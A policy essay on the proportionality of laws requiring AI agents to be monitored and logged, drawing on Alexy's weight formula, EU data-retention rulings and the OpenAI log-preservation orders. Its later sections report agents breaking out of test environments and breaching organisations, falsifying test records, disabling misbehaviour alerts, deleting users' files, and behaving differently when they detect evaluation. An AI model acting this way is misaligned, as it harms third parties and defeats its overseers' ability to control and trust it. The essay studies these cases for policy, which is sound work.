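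In the formula, those two results are 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and 4 ÷ 4 = 1. People can dispute the grades, as Alexy admits about "born Murderer", but he points out that the court gave reasons for them that others can understand and criticise. He argues that anyone who thinks such comparisons are impossible must also claim that nobody can argue rationally about what a constitution requires.

This is a good answer to the charge that balancing is arbitrary, but reasonable judges may still disagree, and a single grade can change the outcome. If judges grade content logs as a serious interference and the evidence as plausible, the bill fails with a score of 2. If they grade the interference as moderate, the same evidence produces a stalemate and the legislature may go ahead. A company selling log storage and a privacy group would probably choose different grades, and both could give reasons.

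The numbers are another weakness. Alexy says they only illustrate the structure of balancing, since lawyers cannot measure interferences precisely. He prefers 1, 2 and 4 to 1, 2 and 3 because he thinks a right's protection should grow faster than the interference. His example on a finer scale of nine grades is life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street. Freedom has a weight of 256 if each grade is worth twice the one below, but only 8 if he numbers the grades from 1 to 9 and subtracts. The doubling scale helps to answer critics who, as *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* reports, fear that balancing deprives rights of their force.

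The choice of scale can decide a case. If gravity is scored as 1, 2 and 3 and the rest of the formula is unchanged, a moderate interference against a serious danger on plausible evidence gives 2 ÷ (3 × 1/2), or about 1.33, so the measure fails. Alexy's scale produces a stalemate in the same case. *Una vez más*, an article on the formula, accepts that there is a consensus on the two laws of balancing but calls their mathematical expression "highly criticizable". *The role of formal principles in weighing fundamental rights (2021)* warns that Alexy's wider account, which counts the legislature's authority when assessing reliability, may become rigid and artificial.

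The laws are therefore more useful to a legislature than the arithmetic. They require the bill's sponsors to grade the intrusion, the danger and the evidence separately, so that weak evidence is visible even when the danger is frightening. Regulators who know the rates and costs can calculate a numerical threshold instead.

### Compulsory records about everyone

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, applied the proportionality test to a 2006 directive that required phone and internet companies to retain traffic and location data about almost everyone. These data show, for example, who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of the communication. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court declared the directive invalid. According to the court's press release, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid (2014)*,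 the directive failed on necessity because it interfered with privacy and data protection in a particularly serious way without limiting the interference to what was strictly necessary.

Several EU states had retention laws of their own. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that states could not require companies to keep traffic and location data in a general and indiscriminate way. Some governments complained that they had lost a tool they needed against crime and threats to national security. The court responded in October 2020 in *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*.

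The court kept the general prohibition but set out exceptions, which its *Press Release No 123/20 (2020)* summarises. The court ranked the aims by gravity and allowed only the gravest to justify the most intrusive records. To protect national security, a state may order companies to retain everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time. To fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security, it may require only targeted retention, for certain categories of people or certain places, chosen on objective and non-discriminatory grounds. Retaining less revealing data is easier to justify. States may require companies to retain everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, for no longer than strictly necessary. They may also require records of users' civil identity, with no fixed time limit.

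Even to justify an order on national security grounds, the state must face a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", not just have a general concern. A government that could only imagine an attack would presumably fail this test, though it does not have to wait for one. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to check that the threat exists and that the order contains the required safeguards. The order must also be temporary. The state can extend it if the threat persists, so old evidence cannot support it forever.

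The court was strict because general retention covers people whose conduct has no link to the aim of the law. It allowed some measures based on suspicion. If investigators have established or reasonably suspect a serious offence, a state may require companies to preserve data they would otherwise delete. It may also require companies to collect data in real time about people whom there is a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism, but only after a court or independent body has reviewed the measure.

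An April 2024 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it easier to justify keeping some records about everyone. It concerned Hadopi, the French authority that pursues people who share copyrighted works online. Copyright holders' organisations collect the IP addresses of suspected sharers, and Hadopi asks internet providers who was using them. It sends two warnings and may take legal action after a third violation. *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, reports that Hadopi makes several million automated requests a year. EDRi explains that in 2020 the court considered general retention of IP addresses a serious interference that only fighting serious crime could justify. Illegal film sharing is not serious crime in this sense.

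*La Quadrature du Net and Others (2024)* held that retaining IP addresses need not be a serious interference if the way companies store them rules out precise conclusions about people's private lives. A state may then require companies to retain them to fight ordinary offences too. Companies can meet the storage condition by keeping identity data, IP addresses and other traffic and location data in "genuinely watertight" separation, and may keep the data only for as long as strictly necessary. Hadopi may use the data only to identify suspects. If someone repeats the offence, a court or independent body must approve before officials link the person's identity to the titles of the works, and that review cannot be entirely automated. An independent body must also regularly check the system for abuse and for how reliably it detects offences.

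The last of these conditions is especially relevant to an evidence threshold because it means suitability has to be reassessed over time. A system that seemed likely to work when the legislature approved it must keep working.

The ruling angered La Quadrature du Net, the group that had brought the case. Its *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) calls the ruling a "major U-turn" that permits mass, automated access to IP addresses for petty purposes. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes it more mildly as a partial departure from the court's strict approach. EDRi doubts that internet providers' current systems meet the separation requirement. It also points out that police now have a reason to describe an intrusion as minor, because doing so spares them a court's review. That criticism would apply to any rule that lets the body seeking the data decide how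 intrusive its request is.

EDRi and the court also disagreed about necessity. EDRi suggested that investigators could identify suspects from the traces they leave elsewhere online, but the court thought this would be more intrusive. EDRi responds that slower methods would force the authority to concentrate on the worst offenders, so fewer people would suffer any intrusion. Both positions are reasonable. The court compared the intrusion on each suspect, while EDRi considered everyone whose data the system handles. A legislature choosing between content logs for a few agents and event logs for all of them would also have to weigh the intrusion on each person against the number of people affected.

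### From phone records to agents' logs

These rulings concern communications data, and nobody seems to have applied them to the logs of AI agents. The main law behind them, the EU directive on privacy and electronic communications, covers providers of communications services, and a company that runs a payment agent may not be one. But the court also relied on the rights to private life and data protection, which also apply to other companies. In 2020 it reached a similar conclusion under the General Data Protection Regulation about laws that require hosting providers to retain personal data indiscriminately.

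The comparison suggests that event logs may be more than a light interference. The court considered the general retention of traffic data a particularly serious interference, even though such data contain no messages. A payment agent's event log could show regular payments to a clinic, a trade union or a church. But the log's main purpose would be to check software, and a law could bar the police from using it against customers. If event logs are a moderate interference, plausible evidence of a serious danger produces a stalemate in Alexy's formula. The legislature could then still require the logs, but it would have less room to rely on weak evidence.

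Drawing on the 2024 ruling, the bill could reduce the intrusion by requiring companies to store customers' identities separately from records of the agents' actions. An investigator could then connect the two only after an independent review. This would be harder with content logs, because people often reveal who they are in what they write.

The bill's aim would also have to fit into the court's ranking of aims. If criminals use hidden instructions to steal from customers, the bill helps to fight crime, and perhaps serious crime if the thefts are large or organised. But if an agent books a room for 900 francs instead of 700, probably no crime is involved. The court's ranking does not establish how much record-keeping a state may require to prevent software mistakes that involve no crime.

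## What monitoring an AI agent intrudes on

Applying Alexy's formula to a bill that requires logging means first deciding how much the logs intrude, and on whom. A payment agent's logs intrude mainly on the customer who gave the instruction and anyone named in a document the agent opened. The severity of the intrusion depends on which kind of monitoring the law requires.

### Seven measures, from mild to intrusive

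A legislature has at least seven measures to choose from. A reasonable order, starting with the one that exposes people least, is:

| Measure | What it collects | Who sees it | What it can detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests with artificial data | The agent's responses to invented tasks | Testers | Failures the testers thought to look for | Building realistic tests |
| Aggregate statistics | Counts and summaries across many sessions | The company, a regulator, perhaps the public | Trends, such as a rise in disputes | Processing the underlying records |
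| Event logs | Actions, times, tools and amounts | Security staff, and a regulator on request | Unusual recipients and suspicious sequences | Storage, and combining records from several companies |
| Real-time automated review | Content, of which it keeps only what it flags | A program, then staff for flagged cases | Known warning signs, early enough to step in | Computing power |
| Content logs | Prompts, documents and outputs | Investigators, and sometimes courts | Breaches of a customer's mandate, hidden instructions | Storage and security |
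| Records of written reasoning | The agent's working notes as well | The same people | Misreadings and unsafe plans | The same, and possibly a slower or weaker model |
| Human reading of sessions | Whole sessions | A person | Questionable judgements | Skilled staff |

This order assumes that each measure runs for the same length of time. A content log that a company deletes after a day could easily be less intrusive than an event log it keeps for five years.

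Unannounced tests of an AI agent intrude least because the tester can use an invented customer and a test card. For employees, unannounced tests would be among the more intrusive measures, since a random alcohol test takes a sample from the worker's body. But tests on a live system can still disrupt people's work. If the agent forwards an invented complaint to an employee, that employee may spend an hour on it.

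Aggregate statistics, such as the number of disputed payments per 10,000, show trends without identifying anyone, but they can leave the cause unclear. A rise in disputes might mean that agents were making more mistakes or that customers were changing their minds more often. Rao and colleagues cite research that found a similar limit in Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study patterns in how people use its models. Clio cannot establish for certain what a user intended.

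Event logs can reveal possible data leaks as well as odd payments. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper with no experimental results, gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step may be harmless on its own, but together they may be a data leak. A program can flag the sequence from an event log without reading the email, if the company keeps both records in one place. Participants in NIST's workshops said that bringing records together is difficult when a system is spread across many servers.

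Automated review involves reading content, but it can discard whatever it does not flag, so it is less intrusive than a log that keeps all content. A two-stage check like the one Srikumar and Nguyen describe at Anthropic can keep the added computation small. Suppose a full check adds 23% to the computation a task requires, and a company runs it on only the 2% of tasks that a light check flags. The full check then adds 0.02 × 23%, or about 0.5%, to total computation. However, an attack that gets past the light check never reaches the full one. The figures also may not hold for a check that compares purchases with a customer's instructions, because Anthropic's checks look for policy violations in a model's output.

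Companies can log less content by sampling. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of network security, where a company may record one in every 1,000 packets of data. At that rate, an attack that hits 100 customers once each has about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), while an attack that hits 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Sampling therefore works well for finding widespread faults but is likely to miss rare ones, even if they are serious.

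Written reasoning is part of a content log, but it should be ranked separately because it can contain guesses about things the customer never mentioned. An agent booking the Geneva hotel might note that the customer probably wants to be near the hospital for treatment. The reasoning could also show that the agent had misread the price limit before it paid. Rao and colleagues cite research that found early signs of promise in this kind of monitoring, although companies may have to accept a slightly weaker model or higher running costs to keep the reasoning useful. They also cite a warning that a model might appear cooperative when watched and pursue other goals when detection is unlikely.

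Human reading is the most intrusive measure because a stranger learns what the customer wrote. A person can judge questions that a program cannot, such as whether an agent rejected a bank's client for a defensible reason or a discriminatory one. But the work is slow and tiring. Cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, and Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that a reviewer with a lot of text to read and little time may approve whatever comes up. A law that required human reading without enough staff could expose what customers wrote while doing little to protect them.

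Few companies publish what monitoring costs. Participants in NIST's workshops complained of the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", but Rao and colleagues give no amounts. A bill's sponsors would have to get them from companies, which have an incentive to estimate high.

Monitoring can be less intrusive when its purpose is clear. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service runs reliably), human factors (how people interact with it), security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A company can check that its payment service is running from event data alone, but it would need the content of the interaction to find out whether the agent misled a customer. A bill without a clear purpose may also be premature. Workshop participants said it is often unclear what to monitor and how, so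 a legislature could require six months of records that nobody knows how to use.

### Whose affairs are in the logs

Customers have the most to gain from monitoring, but the logs contain their data. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of AI assistants owe users duties like those of a trustee, because developers design the assistants to invite reliance and keep control over the assistants' behavior. Users cannot inspect the developer's monitoring or verify that the system serves their interests. Lange proposes, among other measures, monitoring for harm across users as a whole, which supports collecting aggregate statistics more than storing everyone's conversations. The argument is weaker for an agent that someone uses once to book a hotel, since Lange bases it on reliance that builds up over time.

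Monitoring an agent can also expose the employees whose work passes through it. If an employee handles invoices with an agent's help, the event log may show when she started, how often she corrected the agent and how long she took for lunch. The company may have introduced the log to catch attacks, but a manager could use it to rank staff. In comments to NIST on agent security, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warns that a security purpose does not guarantee that such monitoring is lawful. It cites the French data protection authority's €32 million fine against Amazon France Logistique, which France's highest administrative court later reduced.

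Third parties have the least say over monitoring. A customer can choose another agent, but a patient named in a hospital's insurance claims cannot, and may never learn that an agent read the file. In a similar example from ICLE, a hospital needs records of its claims agent's tool use and reasoning to detect hidden instructions and billing anomalies. These records can include patients' health information, and notifying the hospital's staff of the monitoring would not help those patients.

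Companies also have secrets to protect. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and ICLE points out that these often include monitoring. But if a supplier's confidential price list passes through a customer's agent, the customer's content log holds a copy, so the customer's precaution creates a risk for the supplier.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

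A US copyright case shows what can happen when the law compels a company to keep content. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI, partly because they claim people use ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. They asked the court to make OpenAI preserve conversations it would normally delete within 30 days of a user's request, because they suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to avoid paying were more likely to delete their conversations.

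In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve user conversations wholesale, and asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise those that users wanted deleted. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would do this without an order. She then directed it to preserve and separate, with no end date, "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion.

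According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and businesses that built products on OpenAI's models through its API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or businesses with agreements under which OpenAI stores nothing. A person with a free account therefore had less protection than a large company. The order could also reach people who had never opened an OpenAI account, if they used another company's product that ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI stored the conversations separately and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access them.

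There was little evidence behind the order. OpenAI (2025) objected that the news organisations had produced nothing to show that deleted conversations were more likely to contain their articles, and that compliance would take months of engineering time. OpenAI had an obvious interest in winning, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) also suggests that District Judge Sidney Stein identified little more than a plausible motive when he upheld the order in June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

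OpenAI had offered the news organisations a sample of the tens of billions of conversations it keeps anyway. This alternative was less intrusive, but it could not show whether the deleted conversations differed from the ones OpenAI kept. A random sample of the deleted conversations might have shown this while exposing far fewer people. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the court postponed the question of proportionality until it had more information.

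In a lawsuit, it makes some sense to preserve conversations before weighing whether doing so is justified, because deleted ones can't be recovered. A legislature has less reason to do this, because it can run a trial with volunteers before making record-keeping compulsory for everyone.

This order ended by agreement after a little over four months. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), the general duty to preserve data stopped on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to website domains listed by the news organisations. A similarly targeted order might have been possible from the start.

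A company that keeps logs may have to hand them over in court. In January 2026, in another ruling in the litigation, Stein upheld an order that OpenAI produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works (Lee, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). Stein found that Wang had given enough weight to users' privacy (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). A content-log law would create similar archives at every company that runs a payment agent, and litigants would soon ask for them. The sponsors should therefore count disclosure in court as part of the intrusion, unless the bill forbids it.

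The news organisations suing OpenAI over copyright have asked for sanctions, accusing the company of deleting conversation logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denies that it violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

### Logs that reveal less

Companies can reduce the exposure by changing how they keep and share logs. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop in Valencia at which 30 experts discussed such methods. They list layered audit trails, limits on who can see incident records, cryptographic checks and selective disclosure as promising directions for research. For the Geneva booking, a combination of these might work as follows:

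1. The company keeps an event log with a code in place of the customer's name.
2. It encrypts each message in the conversation and gives the key to an independent body.
3. It computes a hash of each message, which is a short string that would change if anyone altered the text, and files the hashes with the regulator.
4. If the customer disputes the price, the independent body unlocks only the message that set the 700-franc limit. The regulator checks its hash to see whether anyone has altered it.
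5. If nobody complains within a set period, the company deletes the messages.

This would intrude much less than a readable archive, but each part has a weakness. A code may not hide the customer, because timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user, according to research on agents cited by Rao and colleagues. Someone who knows when a colleague booked a trip to Geneva might recognise the entry. Software that strips out personal data also misses some sensitive information. In another study that Rao and colleagues cite, such software mostly failed to catch this information in sexually explicit chats. A hash can show that nobody changed a message after the company filed it, but not that the company recorded it honestly.

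Monitoring software can also leak private information. ICLE cites research in which attackers extracted it through components such as filters and output monitors at significantly higher rates than by attacking the model itself. For example, if a filter blocks any output that matches a private record, an attacker can try many guesses and learn that the blocked ones are correct.

Protecting privacy also makes monitoring data less detailed. The Clio researchers, quoted by Rao and colleagues, call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". If a company removes recipients' names from its event log, the log reveals less, but investigators can no longer notice that 50 customers' agents have paid the same stranger. Replacing each name with a consistent code would preserve that pattern but make the recipient easier to identify than removing the name would.

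Jenkins and colleagues sensibly suggest evaluating these systems by checking whether each party can answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. A trial that compares event logs with content logs could include the layered record as a third option.

### The argument that security enlarges surveillance

ICLE describes a "Telemetry Paradox" (telemetry is the data software reports about its own operation). Securing an agent requires detailed monitoring, which increases the amount of personal data a company handles and the risk of surveillance. Jenkins and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about tracing errors, using the example of an agent that watches household devices for intruders. Someone must monitor the agent too, and others with access to the data could use it for purposes the household never agreed to.

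ICLE makes this point while arguing for more monitoring. It thinks unclear privacy and communications laws lead companies, especially small ones, to keep too few logs. It wants NIST to define what telemetry is needed for security, and it prefers technical standards to prescriptive mandates. Its concession is somewhat more credible because an organisation with these aims has little reason to exaggerate the surveillance problem. Its claim that legal uncertainty reduces monitoring of agents is less well supported. The evidence is mostly economic theory and analogies, such as a study that found the General Data Protection Regulation drove about a third of apps from Google's app store.

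ICLE also proposes treating a privacy restriction as needless if the data it covers mainly serves to detect or investigate breaches, reveals less than content, has limits on access, retention and other uses, and carries little privacy risk. Its examples of low-risk data are records of tool use, authentication tokens and error codes. Error codes are a fair choice, but the other two are harder to accept. A stolen authentication token may let a thief into an account, and a record of tool use could show payments to a clinic. Protecting such data would depend largely on the limits on access and retention, so a bill should write them into the monitoring duty instead of leaving them to each company.

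### How far the comparison with employees holds

The law recognises no right to privacy for an AI agent, and whether agents have interests at all is unsettled. For now, a legislature can drop the workplace rules that protect only the worker's body, dignity and private life. It need not notify the agent, for example. Notice might even spoil the evidence, since Rao and colleagues report that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. If agents turn out to have interests, the legislature would have to reassess how serious the intrusion is.

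Rules that protect other people still apply when the monitored worker is an AI agent. The Bărbulescu factors still require clear notice to the employees whose work the agent handles, and customers have at least as good a claim to notice. Limits on the extent of monitoring, access to the logs and further use matter as much as they do when a person is monitored, because a content log exposes the same message whether a person or an agent received it. A regulator should still write down its reasons before ordering a company to log one agent's content, because the order would expose the company's customers and could damage the company's reputation, even if the agent itself has no interests at stake.

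Shared faults call for a larger departure from workplace law. Canadian law generally expects an employer to show a problem in its own workplace before it imposes random alcohol tests. That limit suits employees, since a theft by one cashier is weak evidence that a cashier at another shop steals. But two payment agents that run on the same model may both follow the same hidden instruction, and an attacker who discovers it can use it against both at about the same time. A regulator should therefore be able to rely on evidence from another company when the agents share a model.

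The regulator still has to show that the agents are similar enough for failures in some to justify monitoring the others. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that the same agent can take different steps on different runs of the same task, and two companies may give one model different tools and limits. An agent that can only recommend a hotel will not overspend, even if it shares a model with one that does. The German rule from the brake-pads case, which allowed suspicion of a clearly limited group, would work well here because a regulator could define the group by model version and tools. But suspicion could then justify monitoring thousands of agents at once, which would be close to a general measure. Ten failures from one shared fault show that the fault is real, but the regulator should not count them as ten separate reasons to distrust agents in general.

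Unlike a cashier, an AI agent can be copied and tested on artificial data, which is less intrusive than monitoring its real work. A payment company, for example, can run its agent a thousand times with invented customers and count the failures without intruding on anyone's privacy. Sponsors who want content logs should therefore have to explain why such tests would not be enough.

Rao and colleagues point out that controlled tests cannot reproduce everything that happens in real use. Srikumar and Nguyen add that monitoring is meant to catch failures nobody predicted, which test designers could not have covered. Test results are also too favourable if a model behaves well because it has detected the test. These limits justify some monitoring of real use, though not necessarily of content, and a company could use what it finds to design new tests.

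Updates weaken evidence about an agent in a way that has no close parallel in employment. An employer can learn something about a worker from his long service, but an agent can change overnight. Jenkins and colleagues ask how oversight should change when a company updates an agent, reconfigures it or connects it to new tools, and what evidence should justify recertifying it. Rao and colleagues list similar questions about when to repeat an evaluation and when to stop, but neither group answers its questions. Lange wants developers to disclose material changes to their users, and a regulator would need the same information to know which of its evidence still applied.

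The workplace rule that a surveillance measure should end when the suspicion does still applies, but a monitoring order for an agent should specify the version as well as a date. A regulator might find that version 3 of an agent paid strangers in 12 of 1,000 tests. If the company releases version 4, that result becomes weaker evidence but still has some value, since many updates leave most of a system unchanged. Cancelling the order automatically would let a company escape monitoring by releasing a trivial update. It would be fairer to keep the order in place for a short period while the company repeats the tests on the new version under the regulator's supervision. The company controls the update and can run the tests cheaply, so it is reasonable to make it show that the fault has gone. Good results should expire in the same way, or a company could rely on an old version's clean record after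 giving a new version access to customers' savings accounts.

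## The record of safety problems in AI agents

Whether lawmakers have enough evidence to require monitoring depends partly on what agents have already done. Most of the documented cases date from 2026, and most come from the companies that built the agents. For each case, a legislature would want to know how well established the facts are and how much they reveal about agents in real use. OpenAI, for instance, tests some agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, so even a thoroughly investigated test failure may be a poor guide to how those products behave.

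METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead charts each incident by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and how much it did to avoid detection (METR, 2026). This helps researchers study how agents tend to behave. Lawmakers also need to know the setting, the harm and who checked the account of the incident, because an agent can go far beyond its instructions in a sealed test without affecting anyone, or delete the wrong database without hiding anything.

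### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best documented case. Agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the platform. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat on the test, and most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that 700 joined the attack. Roughly 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI's customers also use.

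Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered systems belonging to OpenAI and to a customer of Modal Labs, another cloud company. OpenAI says its own customers' data and services were unaffected.

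Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find out. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to the agents but decided the test could continue. OpenAI had monitoring and people reviewing the results, but they underestimated what they saw.

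METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the agents' conduct without payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt adds that the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the breach. The security firm CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on the company's own inquiry. The outside evidence about what the agents did that week is strong, but the public depends on OpenAI's account for most of the rest.

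In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had deliberately made the record show a false result. The investigators found no successful change to the original transcripts, and the examples they saw were experiments and easy to spot. But anyone drafting a logging law should assume that an agent may be able to tamper with a log it can access.

### Other failures in testing

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said the incident happened while it was evaluating the model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

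The portal's operator, Services Australia, did not notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI found it in a review of past runs and had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later. It emailed the agency 29 days after that, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia then confirmed the weakness and searched its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI described, so the case is better corroborated than most. The agency rated the impact as low, but the prime minister called the situation unacceptable.

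On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026) adds that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The breaches almost certainly happened, because a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing story. Anthropic's account of their extent is less reliable, because a company might understate the damage or miss some of it.

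A misconfigured test can also make a problem look more widespread than it is. OpenAI describes an incident at Irregular, a company that tests AI models, in which one of OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website. Irregular found no impact beyond that site's own data. It also told OpenAI of related incidents with other developers' models in the same testing environment. A regulator that counted these as independent failures at several companies would overlook the faulty setup they shared. The model's behaviour is still worrying, because having internet access did not force it to break into the site.

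The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. This is one of the few figures in the record with a denominator, and it comes from outside the AI companies. But an unsanctioned action may be harmless, and with so few runs, the true rate for the same tests could easily be about 4% or 12%. The figure also depends on the tasks AISI chose, so multiplying it by the number of agents in use would not give a valid estimate of how many are misbehaving.

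Some reports rest on even weaker evidence. In May, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public software registry, to pause new sign-ups. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later attributed the attack to OpenAI agents, partly because of the packages' names, and that OpenAI is investigating. The law firm also describes a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general alleges that AI developers were looking into tens of thousands of instances of misconduct. That number would be important if proven, but so far it is only an allegation.

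### Failures in ordinary use

The record is much thinner for agents doing real work. In one case, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data in March 2026. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the incident in one sentence and do not explain what task the agent had, how many people's data it exposed, who discovered the exposure or whether anyone outside Meta checked.

In October, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened or turned off alerts in a system that flags misbehaviour by its models. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, writes that this happened during two internal coding tasks. OpenAI listed no affected outside parties and had no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. Even without reported harm, the case matters for a monitoring law because a company might comply fully while its agent disabled the monitoring.

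*OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, describes another case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent. A program generated the monitor's explanation from press coverage. The entry is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish how many users lost data or whether some had given the agent broader permission than they realised.

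Srikumar and Nguyen also cite a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, that could have let an attacker obtain a user's sensitive files. They do not report that anyone had files stolen this way, so the case is evidence of a risk but does not demonstrate actual harm.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. This suggests that agent misbehavior is not limited to one company, although the companies volunteered for the assessment and METR called it a pilot.

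The table below grades the main cases.

| Case | Setting | Source of the evidence | Reported harm | Proof that it happened | Relevance to deployed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Evaluation | OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood | Data, credentials and code taken | Strong | Moderate |
| Medicare portal | Evaluation | OpenAI and Services Australia | Non-public data retrieved | Strong | Moderate |
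| Anthropic's three breaches | Evaluation | Anthropic | Three organisations breached | Moderate | Moderate |
| AISI's 122 runs | Evaluation | AISI | Count of actions, not harm | Moderate | Limited |
| Meta's data exposure | Internal use | Brief published mention | Sensitive data exposed for two hours | Limited | High |
| OpenAI's disabled alerts | Internal use | OpenAI | No outside party listed | Moderate | High |
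| Deleted files and databases | Customer use | Press reports | Users lost data | Limited | High |

The grades are rough, but the cases with the strongest evidence are generally not the most relevant ones. One reason is that a developer can search its own test records without asking anyone, while records of customers' work are private and may be split among several companies.

### Rates, definitions and missing cases

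Even conclusive proof of every incident would not show how often agents fail. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of test and training runs, according to Information Age. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, as emerged at the October hearing. If each of 100 organisations had been affected by 1,000 runs, a billion runs would include 100,000 bad ones, or 1 in 10,000. AISI's figure is about 1 in 12. A politician could give very different impressions of the danger by quoting one figure or the other, yet both could be accurate, because AISI counted unsanctioned actions in its own tests and the hypothetical calculation counts only runs that affected an outside organisation.

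Definitions also vary between incident databases. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). OpenAI's disabled alerts might qualify under the first but not the second. Laws that require companies to report incidents differ in similar ways. Researchers have also not settled how to count repeated failures. The breach of Hugging Face could be one incident, one for each organisation affected or one for each of the 700 agents that took part. A rise in the count from one year to the next may therefore reflect a change in definition or a single event counted many times.

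Near misses are especially hard to find. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries track them systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Such a system would record events like the alert on 27 June. Each report might look minor on its own, but several from different companies could have shown early on that agents were getting out of their test environments.

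Public databases tend to miss cases from ordinary deployment because they depend heavily on news coverage and voluntary submissions. Journalists are more likely to cover a failure involving a government portal than a small business's lost spreadsheet, and people who mistake an agent's failure for their own error may never report it. The record therefore overrepresents dramatic failures, but it may also miss so many small ones that it understates the total.

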